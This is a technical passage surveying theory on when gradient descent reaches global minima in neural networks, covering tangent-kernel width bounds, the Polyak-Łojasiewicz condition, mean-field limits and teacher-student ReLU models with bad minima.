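Boursier and colleagues also measured directly what share of regions contain global or bad minima. They drew Gaussian inputs, took labels from a teacher network with ten neurons, sampled 100 regions at random and found the lowest penalised loss in each. As the theorem predicts, nearly all regions contained a global minimum once the width exceeded the number of patterns. Well below that width, few regions contained a global minimum, but few contained a bad one either. The share with a bad minimum peaked at about 10%. But on orthogonal data, almost every region of a narrow network contained a bad minimum.

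When Boursier and colleagues repeated the experiment with far more examples, the share of bad regions fell towards zero as the number of examples, n, grew, even in under-parameterised networks. This is one of the few measurements that seem to support the conjecture for a fixed network. They attribute the result to the labels, which a small teacher network generated without noise, and argue that the width needed should then depend on the teacher's size and not on n. They tried random labels only on the smaller datasets, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of realisable labels from that of n.

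Another possible explanation would also apply to noisy labels. Adding examples divides the same parameter space into more and smaller regions. With three inputs, a neuron has 184 patterns for 10 examples and 19,804 for 100, about 108 times as many, so a network with ten neurons has about 10²⁰ times as many regions. If a bad minimum stays where it is, the share of regions that contain it falls by the same factor, but just as many starting points may lead to it. In the two-ray network of the first section, adding data does not increase the number of regions, and the bad share stayed constant.

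Boursier and colleagues found similar results in a further experiment that sampled regions by drawing random weights, but this method does not avoid the problem. The region around the minimum still shrinks as examples are added. The share would equal the failure rate of training only if the network never left its starting region.

Gradient descent sometimes fails to avoid bad minima. On orthogonal data, a neuron's on-off pattern never changes under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, so Boursier and colleagues can turn their count of regions into a bound on the probability of success. With random, rotation-symmetric initial weights of any size, training misses the global minimum with probability at least 1 − m·2^(−n*). *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a smaller case, with a single ReLU neuron and two examples whose inputs form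 an obtuse angle. If the neuron does not start out positive on both examples, gradient descent can remain stuck at a bad local minimum because the neuron never fits one of them.

But neurons usually cross many borders during training, so paths that start in a large set of regions can end in a much smaller set of bad ones. Soudry and Hoffer warn that bad minima might have exponentially large basins of attraction, which could cancel the exponentially small volume in their theorem. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* provides an example. For a fixed dataset of distinct examples, the volume theorem makes bad regions arbitrarily rare in a wide enough network, yet the early alignment described in the first section still leads training to a bad stationary point. Once the neurons with positive output weights have aligned, adding a neuron with a negative output weight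 would only raise the loss, whatever its direction.

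## Gradient descent in very wide networks

Gradient descent passes through many regions of the landscape, so the share of regions that are good is not enough to predict where training goes. For very wide networks, theorists can prove that the path itself is short, that the loss falls exponentially along it and that it ends at an exact fit, whatever the rest of the landscape looks like. Most of these proofs require a width that grows with the dataset, in some cases very fast.

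### Why the errors shrink

Take half the sum of squared errors as the loss F, and let r be the list of the n errors, prediction minus label. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of output derivatives. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the parameters move with velocity −Jᵀr, so the errors change according to

dr/dt = −Kr, where K = JJᵀ.

The n × n matrix K is the tangent kernel. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of their two output gradients, so it measures how far a step that corrects example j also moves the prediction on example i. The eigenvalues of K are never negative. If the smallest stays at or above some λ > 0, then

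d|r|²/dt = −2rᵀKr ≤ −2λ|r|²,

and the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−2λt). This argument does not need convexity, but it does need K to stay well behaved while the parameters move.

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, showed that it does in a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and output

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_j ReLU(w_j·x).

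The inputs have length 1, the output weights a_j are random signs that stay fixed, and the hidden weights start as Gaussian random numbers. Each kernel entry is then x_i·x_j times the fraction of neurons that are on for both examples. As the width m grows, the initial kernel approaches a fixed matrix, whose smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. The width of order n⁶ comes from the rest of the proof.

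1. A neuron can switch for an example only if its starting weights lie close to that example's boundary. If no weight vector moves further than a small distance R, at most a share of order R of the neurons switch for any one example. Each of the n² kernel entries then changes by at most order R, which lowers the smallest eigenvalue by at most order n²R. It therefore stays above λ₀/2 if R is a small multiple of λ₀/n².
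2. As long as it does, |r| shrinks at least like exp(−λ₀t/2). The speed of a single weight vector is at most √(n/m)·|r|, so the vector travels no further than 2√n·|r(0)|/(λ₀√m). The starting errors are of order 1 each, which makes |r(0)| of order √n and the distance of order n/(λ₀√m).
3. This distance is smaller than R if m is at least of order n⁶/λ₀⁴.

The first two steps rely on each other, but the argument is not circular. If any weight vector ever moved a distance R, there would be a first moment when this happened. The kernel would be well behaved until then, so the second step would limit the movement to less than R, which is a contradiction. Every weight vector therefore moves less than R.

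Extra neurons help because each has to make only a small part of the correction. In this regime, called lazy training, the hidden neurons respond to almost the same inputs at the end of training as at the start. The theory therefore doesn't cover the learning of new features, which many researchers consider essential to the success of deep networks.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

A more general way to describe such losses dates from 1963. A loss F with lowest value F* satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition if, for some μ > 0,

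½|∇F|² ≥ μ(F − F*).

The gradient can then vanish only at a global minimum. In *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, Liu, Zhu and Belkin use a variant that they call PL*, which replaces F* with zero and has to hold only on a chosen set of parameters:

½|∇F|² ≥ μF.

For the squared loss, |∇F|² = rᵀKr, so PL* holds wherever the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least μ. Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove that if PL* holds in a ball of radius 2ℓ|r(0)|/μ around the starting point, where ℓ bounds how fast the outputs can change with the parameters, then the ball contains an exact fit. Gradient descent with a small enough step size η converges to one, and each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ημ.

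The toy loss F = (vw − 1)² shows how PL* differs from convexity. It satisfies ½|∇F|² = 2(v² + w²)F, so PL* holds everywhere outside any small circle around the saddle at the origin. But the loss is not convex, because its minima lie on a curve. The points (2, ½) and (½, 2) both have zero loss, while the point halfway between them has a loss of about 0.32. For the same reason, over-parameterised losses are generally non-convex even arbitrarily close to a global minimum. An under-parameterised loss typically has isolated minima and is convex close to each of them. Adding data past n = p can therefore make the loss closer to convex around a minimum, but this does not help training find the right minimum.

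### How the required width grows with the data

Adding an example can never raise the smallest eigenvalue of K, because the old kernel is a block of the new one. Near-duplicate inputs make it much smaller. In the ReLU network above, λ₀ is at most ½, and a single pair of inputs 1.8 degrees apart lowers it to about 0.005 or less. For n = 1,000, the formula n⁶/λ₀⁴, without its constant factor, gives 1.6 × 10¹⁹ neurons when λ₀ is ½ and about 10²⁷ with such a pair.

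For deep ReLU networks, *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* proves convergence at a width polynomial in n, the depth and 1/φ, where φ is the smallest distance between two inputs. It does not give the polynomial explicitly, but describes it as large and perhaps irrelevant at practical sizes. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, put this width at order n²⁴/φ⁸ and reduce it to n⁸/φ⁴ with tighter bounds on the gradient and the length of the optimisation path. For stochastic gradient descent with a fixed batch size, their bound is n¹⁷/φ⁸.

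Zou and Gu also show that λ₀ is at least of order φ/n². In the worst case, the condition of Du and colleagues therefore becomes n¹⁴/φ⁴, which is far more neurons than n⁸/φ⁴. On well-separated inputs, λ₀ need not shrink like 1/n², so n⁶/λ₀⁴ can be smaller than n⁸/φ⁴. Either way, the required width grows faster with more data than the exponent of n suggests, because φ shrinks too. Among n random points on an ordinary sphere, the closest two are typically at a distance of order 1/n, so n⁸/φ⁴ grows like n¹².

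Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2019), in *Towards moderate overparameterization*, came much closer to realistic sizes by counting parameters instead of neurons. For one hidden layer of softplus neurons and random unit inputs, with n between d and a constant times d², they require

√(md) ≥ Cn.

The number of hidden weights must therefore be of order n², or a million for 1,000 examples. For ReLU, the right-hand side becomes Cn²/d. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to n/d, so doubling the data doubles it. In their experiments, gradient descent found an exact fit once the parameters outnumbered the examples by a constant factor. They did not close the gap between this and the theoretical requirement.

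Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022), in *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, closed the gap up to logarithmic factors. For deep networks with smooth activations, they prove that the smallest eigenvalue is large at initialisation if the number of weights between the last two hidden layers grows slightly faster than n, so layers of roughly √n neurons are enough. To prove that training also converges, they use an unusual initialisation. Each neuron in the last hidden layer is paired with an identical one that has the opposite output weight, which makes the initial output zero, and the variance of these output weights is larger than usual by a factor of d³n².

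The table compares these bounds for 1,000 well-separated inputs with 100 coordinates each. It sets φ to 1 and λ₀ to ½, and leaves out constants, logarithms and the dependence on depth.

| Result | Activation | Width | Neurons for n = 1,000 | Factor if n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* | ReLU | n²⁴/φ⁸ | 10⁷² | 16.8 million |
| Zou and Gu | ReLU | n⁸/φ⁴ | 10²⁴ | 256 |
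| Du and colleagues | ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 64 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | n⁴/d³ | 1 million | 16 |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | softplus | n²/d | 10,000 | 4 |
| Bombari and colleagues | smooth | √n in each of two layers | 32 | 1.4 |

The logarithms make the condition in the last row much less practical than it looks. In full, it requires n log⁸ n to be small compared with the number of weights between the last two hidden layers. For n = 1,000, log⁸ n is about 5.2 million, so the theorem would require more than 5 billion weights, or two layers of 72,000 neurons. Bombari and colleagues say that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet satisfy the condition for networks whose layers are about as wide as the input, but that is true only if the logarithms are ignored. For CIFAR-10, n is 50,000 and d² is about 9.4 million, but log⁸ n alone is about 190 million.

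Their experiments suggest that the logarithms come from the proof. They trained four-layer ReLU networks on random inputs and targets, with every hidden layer as wide as the input. The final loss dropped from 1 to 0 when the widths reached the order of √n. They also cite earlier results in which 20 parameters per example were enough to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The theorem does not apply if d stays fixed while n grows without limit. Each layer can be wider than the previous one by at most a constant factor, so the number of weights between two layers is at most of order d². A dataset that keeps gaining images of the same size therefore eventually violates the theorem's condition.

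Classification needs less width than regression, because the network only has to put each example on the right side of a boundary. Bombari and colleagues cite proofs for ReLU networks in which the required width grows only as a power of log n. These proofs assume that a margin separates the classes, which will not remain true as a noisy dataset grows.

### When examples outnumber parameters

The Jacobian has p columns, so the rank of K = JJᵀ is at most p. When n exceeds p, at least n − p eigenvalues are zero at every point in parameter space. If the errors lie in one of these zero directions, then Jᵀr = 0, and gradient descent stops even though the errors remain. Liu, Zhu and Belkin prove that at any point where the smallest eigenvalue is zero, some choice of labels makes gradient descent stop in this way. No network with n > p can therefore satisfy PL* for all labels.

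For particular labels it still can. Take the two-parameter model f(x) = vwx and n examples with labels y = x. The errors are (vw − 1)x_i, and

½|∇F|² = (v² + w²)(Σx²)F.

Away from v = w = 0, PL* therefore holds for any number of examples. Although n − 1 of the n eigenvalues are zero, the error vector always points in the one direction where the eigenvalue is positive. If the labels are noisy, PL* fails at the best fit, where the gradient is zero but the loss is not. The original PL condition still holds with the same constant, because it compares the loss with its lowest value F* rather than zero. Once n exceeds p, the proof based on the smallest eigenvalue no longer applies, but training may still succeed.

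### Small eigenvalues and natural labels

Even when n is below p, the smallest eigenvalue poorly predicts how training goes. In *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, Marreddy and Liu (2026) trained a five-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The loss fell quickly, but the standard bound stayed almost flat because the smallest eigenvalue was tiny. They note that this eigenvalue is typically even smaller for larger datasets.

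If K stays constant, the error along its i-th eigenvector shrinks at a rate set by the i-th eigenvalue λ_i. The smallest eigenvalue controls the loss only if much of the error lies along the corresponding eigenvector. Marreddy and Liu found that it does not. Apart from the few largest eigenvalues, the squared component of the labels along each eigenvector was roughly proportional to λ_i², and that of the errors to λ_i. This held throughout training, for both a convolutional and a fully connected network. Their improved bound on the loss after t steps is proportional to

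tr[(I − ηK)²ᵗ K],

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. It uses every eigenvalue and closely follows the measured curve.

Suppose K has eigenvalues 1 and 0.001, and the initial squared errors along the corresponding eigenvectors are in the same proportion. When the first squared error has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the total loss is about 1.1% of its starting value. The bound based on the smallest eigenvalue guarantees only that the loss is at most about 99.5% of its starting value.

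The alignment arises because similar inputs usually have similar labels. Two inputs separated by a small angle θ produce an eigenvalue of order θ, whose eigenvector measures the difference between their two predictions. If the labels differ by at most a multiple of θ, training has little error to correct in that direction. New examples that resemble old ones therefore add small eigenvalues but little error that is slow to remove. Random labels would not have this property. The result makes the conjecture more plausible for natural data, but it does not test networks with n > p. The theory assumes very wide networks, and Marreddy and Liu measured the alignment in batches of 100 pictures, for which the kernel has only 100 eigenvalues.

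### Convergence away from the starting point

Several recent results do not require the weights to stay near their initial values. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to every step and a matching penalty on the weights. In the long run, the parameters then follow their initial Gaussian distribution, reweighted in favour of low loss. The paper uses an inequality inspired by the second law of thermodynamics to show that events that are very unlikely at the start remain unlikely throughout training. A badly conditioned kernel is such an event, so the kernel stays usable even though the weights move far from their initial values.

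Their theorem shows that in deep networks with smooth, bounded activations, the loss falls exponentially, but only to a positive floor. For n well-separated inputs, the inverse temperature β, which is higher when there is less noise, must be at least of order n. The width must be at least of order βn, and therefore n², ignoring logarithmic factors. In a deep network with conventional scaling and initial outputs of order 1, one part of the floor is of order n²/β. A low floor then requires β well above n² and a width well above n³, which is a billion neurons per layer for 1,000 examples. For networks with one hidden layer, they also prove that the loss converges to zero if the noise is eventually removed.

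*From Sublinear to Linear* (2025) takes a more local approach, looking for regions in the loss landscape of a finite-width network where a PL condition holds. But its argument again uses a positive lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue, which is impossible once n exceeds p.

Other theorems require less width but give weaker guarantees. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) requires only one wide block near the output, with more than n·d neurons. Gradient descent then approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Exact stationary points outside a small exceptional set are global minima, but the theorem does not rule out training ending near this set.

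*Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) proves that gradient descent converges towards zero gradient in networks of any width. For smooth activations and any depth, starting point or dataset, the smallest squared gradient norm over T steps has an upper bound that shrinks as T^(−1/L), where L is the number of layers. With ten layers, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many steps. The theorem applies to a fixed network with any amount of data, but a point with zero gradient may be a bad minimum.

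### Infinitely many neurons

A different limit removes the dataset size from the problem. If the output is the average over the neurons, with a factor of 1/m instead of 1/√m, each neuron has to move a substantial distance to change it. As m goes to infinity, a distribution ρ over the weights of a single neuron describes the whole network:

f(x) = ∫ a σ(w·x) dρ(a, w),

where σ is the activation. The output is linear in ρ, so a convex loss is also convex in ρ. Training becomes a flow of this distribution, which a partial differential equation describes. Physicists use the same approach for large numbers of interacting particles and call it a mean-field limit.

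Convexity in ρ does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent can only move existing neurons, not add new ones where they would help. In 2018 Chizat and Bach proved that if the initial neurons cover all directions and the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. If the flow converged to a higher loss, then by convexity, adding neurons in some direction would lower the loss. But some neurons already point almost that way, and gradient descent would make them grow, so the flow could not have converged there. Du and Lee's proof for quadratic networks uses spare neurons in the same way.

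The argument applies to the population loss as well as to a finite dataset. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, also in 2018, analysed stochastic gradient descent on the population loss, with a new example at each step. They proved that it converges close to a global minimum when the steps include noise, so unlimited data do not prevent convergence in this limit.

The conditions are demanding, though. Chizat and Bach assume that the flow converges and do not give a rate. Du and colleagues point out that their treatment of ReLU networks is only formal.

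Real networks also have finitely many neurons, and their training path can drift away from the infinite-width one. Bounding this drift is the problem of "propagation of chaos". *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) explains that existing results typically give no useful bound at a specific finite width. In the classical estimates, the error for a network of width m can grow with training time t like exp(Ct)/√m, for some constant C. These estimates are informative only up to a time of order log m, and doubling that time requires squaring the width. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) addresses this growth with time. Even a perfect bound on the drift would not show how fast the infinite-width flow reaches low loss, and finite networks can still have bad minima with unlimited data.

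### Behaving as if over-parameterised

Liu, Zhu and Belkin propose a way to apply the PL* theory to networks with fewer parameters than examples. Practitioners usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the inequality has to hold only until then. They therefore require

½|∇F|² ≥ μF wherever F ≥ ε,

and allow any landscape at all below the threshold ε. If this holds in a large enough ball around the start, gradient descent brings the loss below ε after a number of steps proportional to log(F(0)/ε), where F(0) is the initial loss.

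They conjecture that many large systems behave as if they were over-parameterised from initialisation to the early stopping point. At first, such a model reduces its errors as if it could fit all the data. It reaches the limits of its size only when the loss is already small, and the local minima that trap it all have loss below ε. This is speculation about large models trained on equally large datasets, and they leave a precise analysis to others.

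The conjecture is compatible with the zero eigenvalues. For the squared loss, the largest μ that works at a given point is

|∇F|²/(2F) = rᵀKr/|r|².

This is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, in which each weight is the share of the squared error along that eigenvector. It can be far above zero even when most eigenvalues are zero, if the errors lie mainly along the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues. Marreddy and Liu measured this kind of alignment. Bu, Xu and Mao's finding that losses behave much like convex functions after a short initial period is also consistent with this, but it does not establish this inequality.

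Noisy labels limit how low ε can be. Suppose the ordinary PL condition holds with equality and constant μ₀, as in the model vwx while v² + w² stays fixed. The relaxed condition then holds with constant μ down to the loss

ε = F*/(1 − μ/μ₀).

With μ = μ₀/2, this is twice the lowest possible loss. To get within 1% of the lowest loss, μ must fall to about a hundredth of μ₀, even though training does not slow down by that factor. For a very noisy dataset, the original PL condition describes success better.

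As stated, the conjecture is hard to refute. It concerns "many" systems, so a single failure does not contradict it, and it does not specify ε. If ε is the loss at which training stopped, any run that made steady progress confirms the conjecture, even if it ended in a bad minimum. A proper test would fix ε in advance, such as slightly above the lowest loss that any known training method reaches with the same network and data.

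Researchers can track the ratio |∇F|²/(2F) during training because it needs only the gradient and the loss. Averaging the loss over the examples makes the ratio comparable across datasets of different sizes. In the model vwx with labels y = x, the ratio is then (v² + w²) times the average of x², which settles to a constant as the number of examples n grows. If the ratio in large networks fell towards zero with more data while the loss was still well above ε, that would be strong evidence against the conjecture. The non-convergence theorem of Do and colleagues does not refute the conjecture, because a network can miss the exact minimum and still reach a loss below ε.

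## Student networks wider than their teacher, with unlimited data

The third reading of the conjecture is that a student with more neurons than its teacher has a benign landscape however much data it is trained on. Theorists have tested this mainly on one small model. In that model, bad minima can persist at every student width, but adding one or two neurons often makes gradient descent much less likely to end in one.

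### A model without a sample size

The student and the teacher each have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, without biases, and all output weights equal 1:

f(x) = Σ ReLU(w_i·x), with i from 1 to m, and g(x) = Σ ReLU(v_j·x), with j from 1 to k.

The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is the population loss, ½E[(f(x) − g(x))²], where E stands for the average over all inputs. Multiplying out the square leaves only averages over pairs of neurons. For two weight vectors a and b at an angle θ, this average is

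E[ReLU(a·x) ReLU(b·x)] = |a||b| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / 2π.

The loss therefore depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, not on the number of examples. Most papers also assume that the teacher's vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which requires d ≥ k.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, describe all the global minima of this loss. At each minimum, every student vector is a teacher vector multiplied by a nonnegative number, and the multipliers for each teacher vector add up to 1. When m = k, there are k! global minima, which differ only in the order of the neurons. When m > k, several student neurons can share one teacher neuron in any proportion, so the global minima form continuous sets.

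### Bad minima at equal width

In 2018 Safran and Shamir proved with the help of a computer that the model has bad local minima when the student and teacher both have between 6 and 20 neurons. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, outline the proof:

1. Gradient descent finds a candidate point with positive loss.
2. The computer shows that the gradient there is at most ε and the curvature at least λ in every direction. It also finds a bound B on how fast the curvature changes nearby.
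3. Moving a distance t away in any direction then raises the loss by at least t(λt/2 − Bt²/6 − ε). If ε is small enough, this is positive for some t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a sphere of radius t than at its centre, so there is a local minimum inside. Another bound shows that the loss at this minimum is not zero.

Safran and Shamir also ran gradient descent from random starts, and it often got stuck. Huang and colleagues repeated these experiments with 10,000 starts for each pair of widths and report results close to the originals.

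| Teacher neurons (k) | Runs ending in a bad minimum, m = k | Runs ending in a bad minimum, m = k + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| 12 | 54.6% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 78.0% | 18.1% |
| 17 | 86.8% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 92.5% | 51.5% |

With two extra neurons, Safran and Shamir found no bad minima for students up to 20 neurons wide. The data are already unlimited, so more data cannot change the rates in the table, but a larger teacher makes them worse. One extra neuron almost eliminates failure when the teacher has 8 neurons, but about half the runs still fail when it has 19.

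### Splitting a neuron

Adding a neuron can turn an existing bad minimum into a saddle. The argument splits one neuron of the narrower student into two.

1. Replace a student vector w with two vectors, αw and (1 − α)w, where α is between 0 and 1. Their outputs add up to that of the original neuron, so the function and the loss are unchanged.
2. Each new neuron is on for the same inputs as the old one, so its gradient is the same. If the old gradient was zero, the new one is too.
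3. Now move the two neurons in opposite directions, to αw + u and (1 − α)w − u, which a single neuron cannot do. For most inputs both are on or both are off, and the changes cancel. Near the boundary w·x = 0, one can be on while the other is off, and their combined output rises slightly.
4. If the student's output near this boundary was too low on average, with inputs weighted by (u·x)², the rise lowers the loss and the point is a saddle. If the output was too high for every direction u, the point can remain a local minimum.

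Zimmermann and colleagues cite Fukumizu and Amari's 2000 study of duplicated neurons for the fact that either outcome is possible. Safran and colleagues prove that at every bad minimum with m ≤ k, at least one neuron gives a saddle when split, if the lengths of the student vectors sum to at most k. They could not prove that every minimum meets this condition, so they checked it experimentally. For each width from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from standard random starts and 100 times from very large initial weights. All the minima they found met the condition, and splitting any neuron at any of them would have produced a saddle. The theorem does not cover minima that exist only in the wider network.

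Splitting also works with a finite dataset. Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, classify the results for smooth activations and the training loss. The two copies keep the hidden weights w of the original neuron, and its output weight a is divided into λa and (1 − λ)a. The possible values of λ trace out a line of points with zero gradient and equal loss, which they call a stationary plateau. What happens there depends on the matrix

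H = a Σ e_i σ″(w·x_i) x_i x_iᵀ,

where e_i is the error on example i and σ″ the second derivative of the activation. Moving the copies by (1 − λ)u and −λu leaves the output unchanged to first order. To second order it changes half the sum of squared errors by

½ λ(1 − λ) uᵀHu.

Suppose the original point was a non-degenerate minimum. If uᵀHu is positive for every u, the plateau has minima where λ is between 0 and 1 and saddles where λ is outside that range. If uᵀHu is positive for some u and negative for others, every point on the plateau is a saddle. Splitting a neuron at a saddle always gives more saddles. None of this requires more parameters than examples, so extra width can create a way out of a bad minimum even when the dataset is too large to fit.

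Duplicating neurons also changes how many good and bad critical points there are. Şimşek and co-authors analysed in 2021 how duplicated and reordered neurons produce both exact fits and other critical points. If the teacher has four neurons, a four-neuron student can copy it in 24 ways, but can copy any given three-neuron network, using each of that network's neurons at least once, in 36. A ten-neuron student can copy the teacher in 818,520 ways and the smaller network in only 55,980. Each way gives a family of points, though, and the counts don't measure how many starting points lead to each family.

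### Flatter global minima

Extra neurons also make the landscape less regular around the global minima. Safran and colleagues prove that when the student and teacher have the same number of neurons (m = k), the loss is strongly convex near every global minimum, so gradient descent that starts close enough converges quickly. With even one extra neuron, the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of a global minimum, at least for minima where no student vector is zero.

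The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which underlies many of the convergence proofs in the previous section, fails there too. Suppose two student neurons that share a teacher neuron move a small distance δ in opposite directions. The output changes by about δ, but only for inputs within about δ of the boundary, so the loss is of order δ³. The gradient is of order δ², so the ratio |∇F|²/F is of order δ and shrinks to zero near the minimum. Proofs that need a positive lower bound on this ratio do not apply near these minima, and training may slow down as it approaches them.

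The problem arises only when the movements of student neurons that share a teacher neuron cancel or nearly cancel. In most other directions the loss curves upwards. Safran and colleagues prove that gradient descent with small random perturbations converges if it starts nearby. Their proof assumes a curvature condition that they tested numerically but did not prove for this model.

### Neurons that point the wrong way

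Huang and colleagues use physics methods to describe the minima of wider students. They track the inner products between weight vectors instead of the weights themselves, which gives a closed set of equations that does not depend on d. The solutions also describe stochastic gradient descent with a new example at every step, if the steps are small enough and the input dimension is large.

The final losses of the failed runs clustered around a few values. Each value corresponded to a different number of student neurons pointing roughly opposite to a teacher neuron. The other student neurons had adjusted to compensate, which kept the misaligned neurons from turning round.

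The identity

ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z

helps to explain why this works. A student neuron with weights −v instead of v has the correct absolute-value part, because |−z| = |z|, and only its linear part has the wrong sign. The missing term is v·x. In a student with 17 neurons, the other 16 can supply it if each adds v/8 to its weights, at a small cost in the accuracy of their own absolute-value parts. In a wider network each neuron has to adjust less, which may be why traps become more common as the teacher grows. With the erf activation, a smooth S-shaped curve, reversing a neuron reverses its whole output, and Huang and colleagues found no wrong-way neurons in a few runs.

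They assumed that all wrong-way neurons behave like one another, and that all the other neurons behave like one another. For m = k, this reduces the conditions for a critical point to 11 equations with 11 unknowns. The losses at the solutions closely match those at which the runs stopped.

For a teacher with 17 neurons, they counted where 10,000 random starts ended:

| Wrong-way neurons | m = 17 | m = 18 | m = 19 |
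|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |
| Other outcomes | 3.85% | 18.79% | 0.01% |

One extra neuron eliminated the mildest traps, those with a single wrong-way neuron, and nearly eliminated those with two. But it did not reduce the share of runs that ended with four. The share of other outcomes rose, which include runs that had not settled (about 6% in the earlier count for m = 18) and minima with five or more wrong-way neurons.

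The surviving minima are not split copies of minima from the narrower student, so the theorem by Safran and colleagues does not apply to them. Huang and colleagues also tested the old minima. They took bad minima at m = k, perturbed the weights slightly and let training continue. The network returned to the same minimum, but after they added an idle neuron, even small perturbations made it move away.

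In the master's thesis *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Huang (2026) studied the same model and looked for low-loss paths between pairs of bad minima with the same number of wrong-way neurons. When the student and teacher had equal width, every path crossed a visible barrier. With one extra neuron in the student, the middle of the path often reached the global minimum, which suggests that the remaining bad minima have narrow basins. The method was sensitive to rounding errors and to how finely it divided the path, and Huang treats the results as exploratory.

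The exact success rates are less certain than the two decimal places suggest. Huang and colleagues report 99.63% for m = 19 in the count above but only 77.50% in a comparison of training methods, for what appears to be the same experiment, and do not explain the difference. Slow convergence near the global minima might account for it. When both layers were trained, the rate was 99.48%. Two extra neurons are also not always enough. With a teacher of 20 neurons and 1,000 starts, some runs with 22 student neurons got stuck.

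Extra student neurons also need to be able to shrink, or to match a teacher neuron jointly with other student neurons. When Huang and colleagues kept every student vector at a fixed length, a student with 19 neurons could not reach zero loss because it could not reduce the output of its two unneeded neurons to zero.

These traps have low loss. In the thesis, the minima with two to six wrong-way neurons at m = 18 have losses between about 0.012 and 0.039. A constant output would have a loss of at least 2.9, so even the worst minimum leaves only about 1.3% of the variation in the teacher's output unexplained. This fits the conjecture by Liu, Zhu and Belkin that the minima which trap large networks all have low loss. Such a run would often be good enough for someone who needs an error of 1% of the variation, but not for someone who wants to recover the teacher's neurons.

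### Why extra neurons are not lottery tickets

A popular explanation for the success of wide networks compares them to a lottery, an idea that goes back to Frankle and Carbin. In 2019 they found that a large trained network contains small subnetworks that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone from their original starting weights. They called these subnetworks winning tickets and conjectured, without testing it, that large networks train more easily because they contain more possible winners.

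Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, tested the winning-ticket explanation with a teacher that had four hidden neurons. They first collected winning tickets, which were starting weights from which a four-neuron student reached a loss below 10⁻²⁰. They then added one randomly initialised neuron to each set of starting weights and trained again. If a winning ticket were enough, every run should have succeeded, but only about 65% did. The new neuron changes the student's errors, and therefore the gradients of the original four neurons.

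Martinelli and colleagues also compared failure rates at different widths. A student with eight neurons contains 70 groups of four. If half of all four-neuron students failed, and each group succeeded or failed independently, the lottery explanation would predict a failure rate of at most 2⁻⁷⁰ at width eight. The researchers estimated the failure rate at width four from 4,000 runs and used it to make such predictions for wider students. Measured failure rates fell with width, but far more slowly than predicted. The groups share neurons, so they are not independent.

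In another experiment, with a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, Martinelli and colleagues took winning tickets and restored some of the connections that pruning had removed. They chose the restored connections' weights to oppose the ticket's first gradient step as strongly as possible. Training then continued normally, but accuracy still fell.

They propose instead that extra neurons add dimensions through which training can escape bad minima, as in neuron splitting. The experiments above are evidence against the lottery explanation, but they do not show which route training takes out of a minimum. They are also a reason to be cautious about any estimate that treats neurons as independent attempts at the same task.

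### A trap at every student width

In October 2026, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that extra neurons do not always remove every bad minimum. Their teacher has two inputs and three neurons, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at 0°, 150° and 240°. The population loss has a bad local minimum for every student with three or more neurons. The student also trains its output weights, but a neuron's output weight and the length of its weight vector matter only through their product, called the neuron's strength.

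At the minimum for three student neurons, each neuron points almost directly away from a teacher neuron.

| Teacher neuron | Opposite direction | Nearest student neuron | Its strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 180° | 190.1° | 1.39 |
| 150° | 330° | 319.9° | 1.00 |
| 240° | 60° | 65.4° | 0.60 |

The teacher's three vectors nearly cancel (their sum has length about 0.52), so the linear part of its output is small. The student can therefore reverse all three neurons and correct most of the resulting error with small changes in angle and strength. This leaves a loss of about 0.0042, or 1.7% of the loss of the best constant output.

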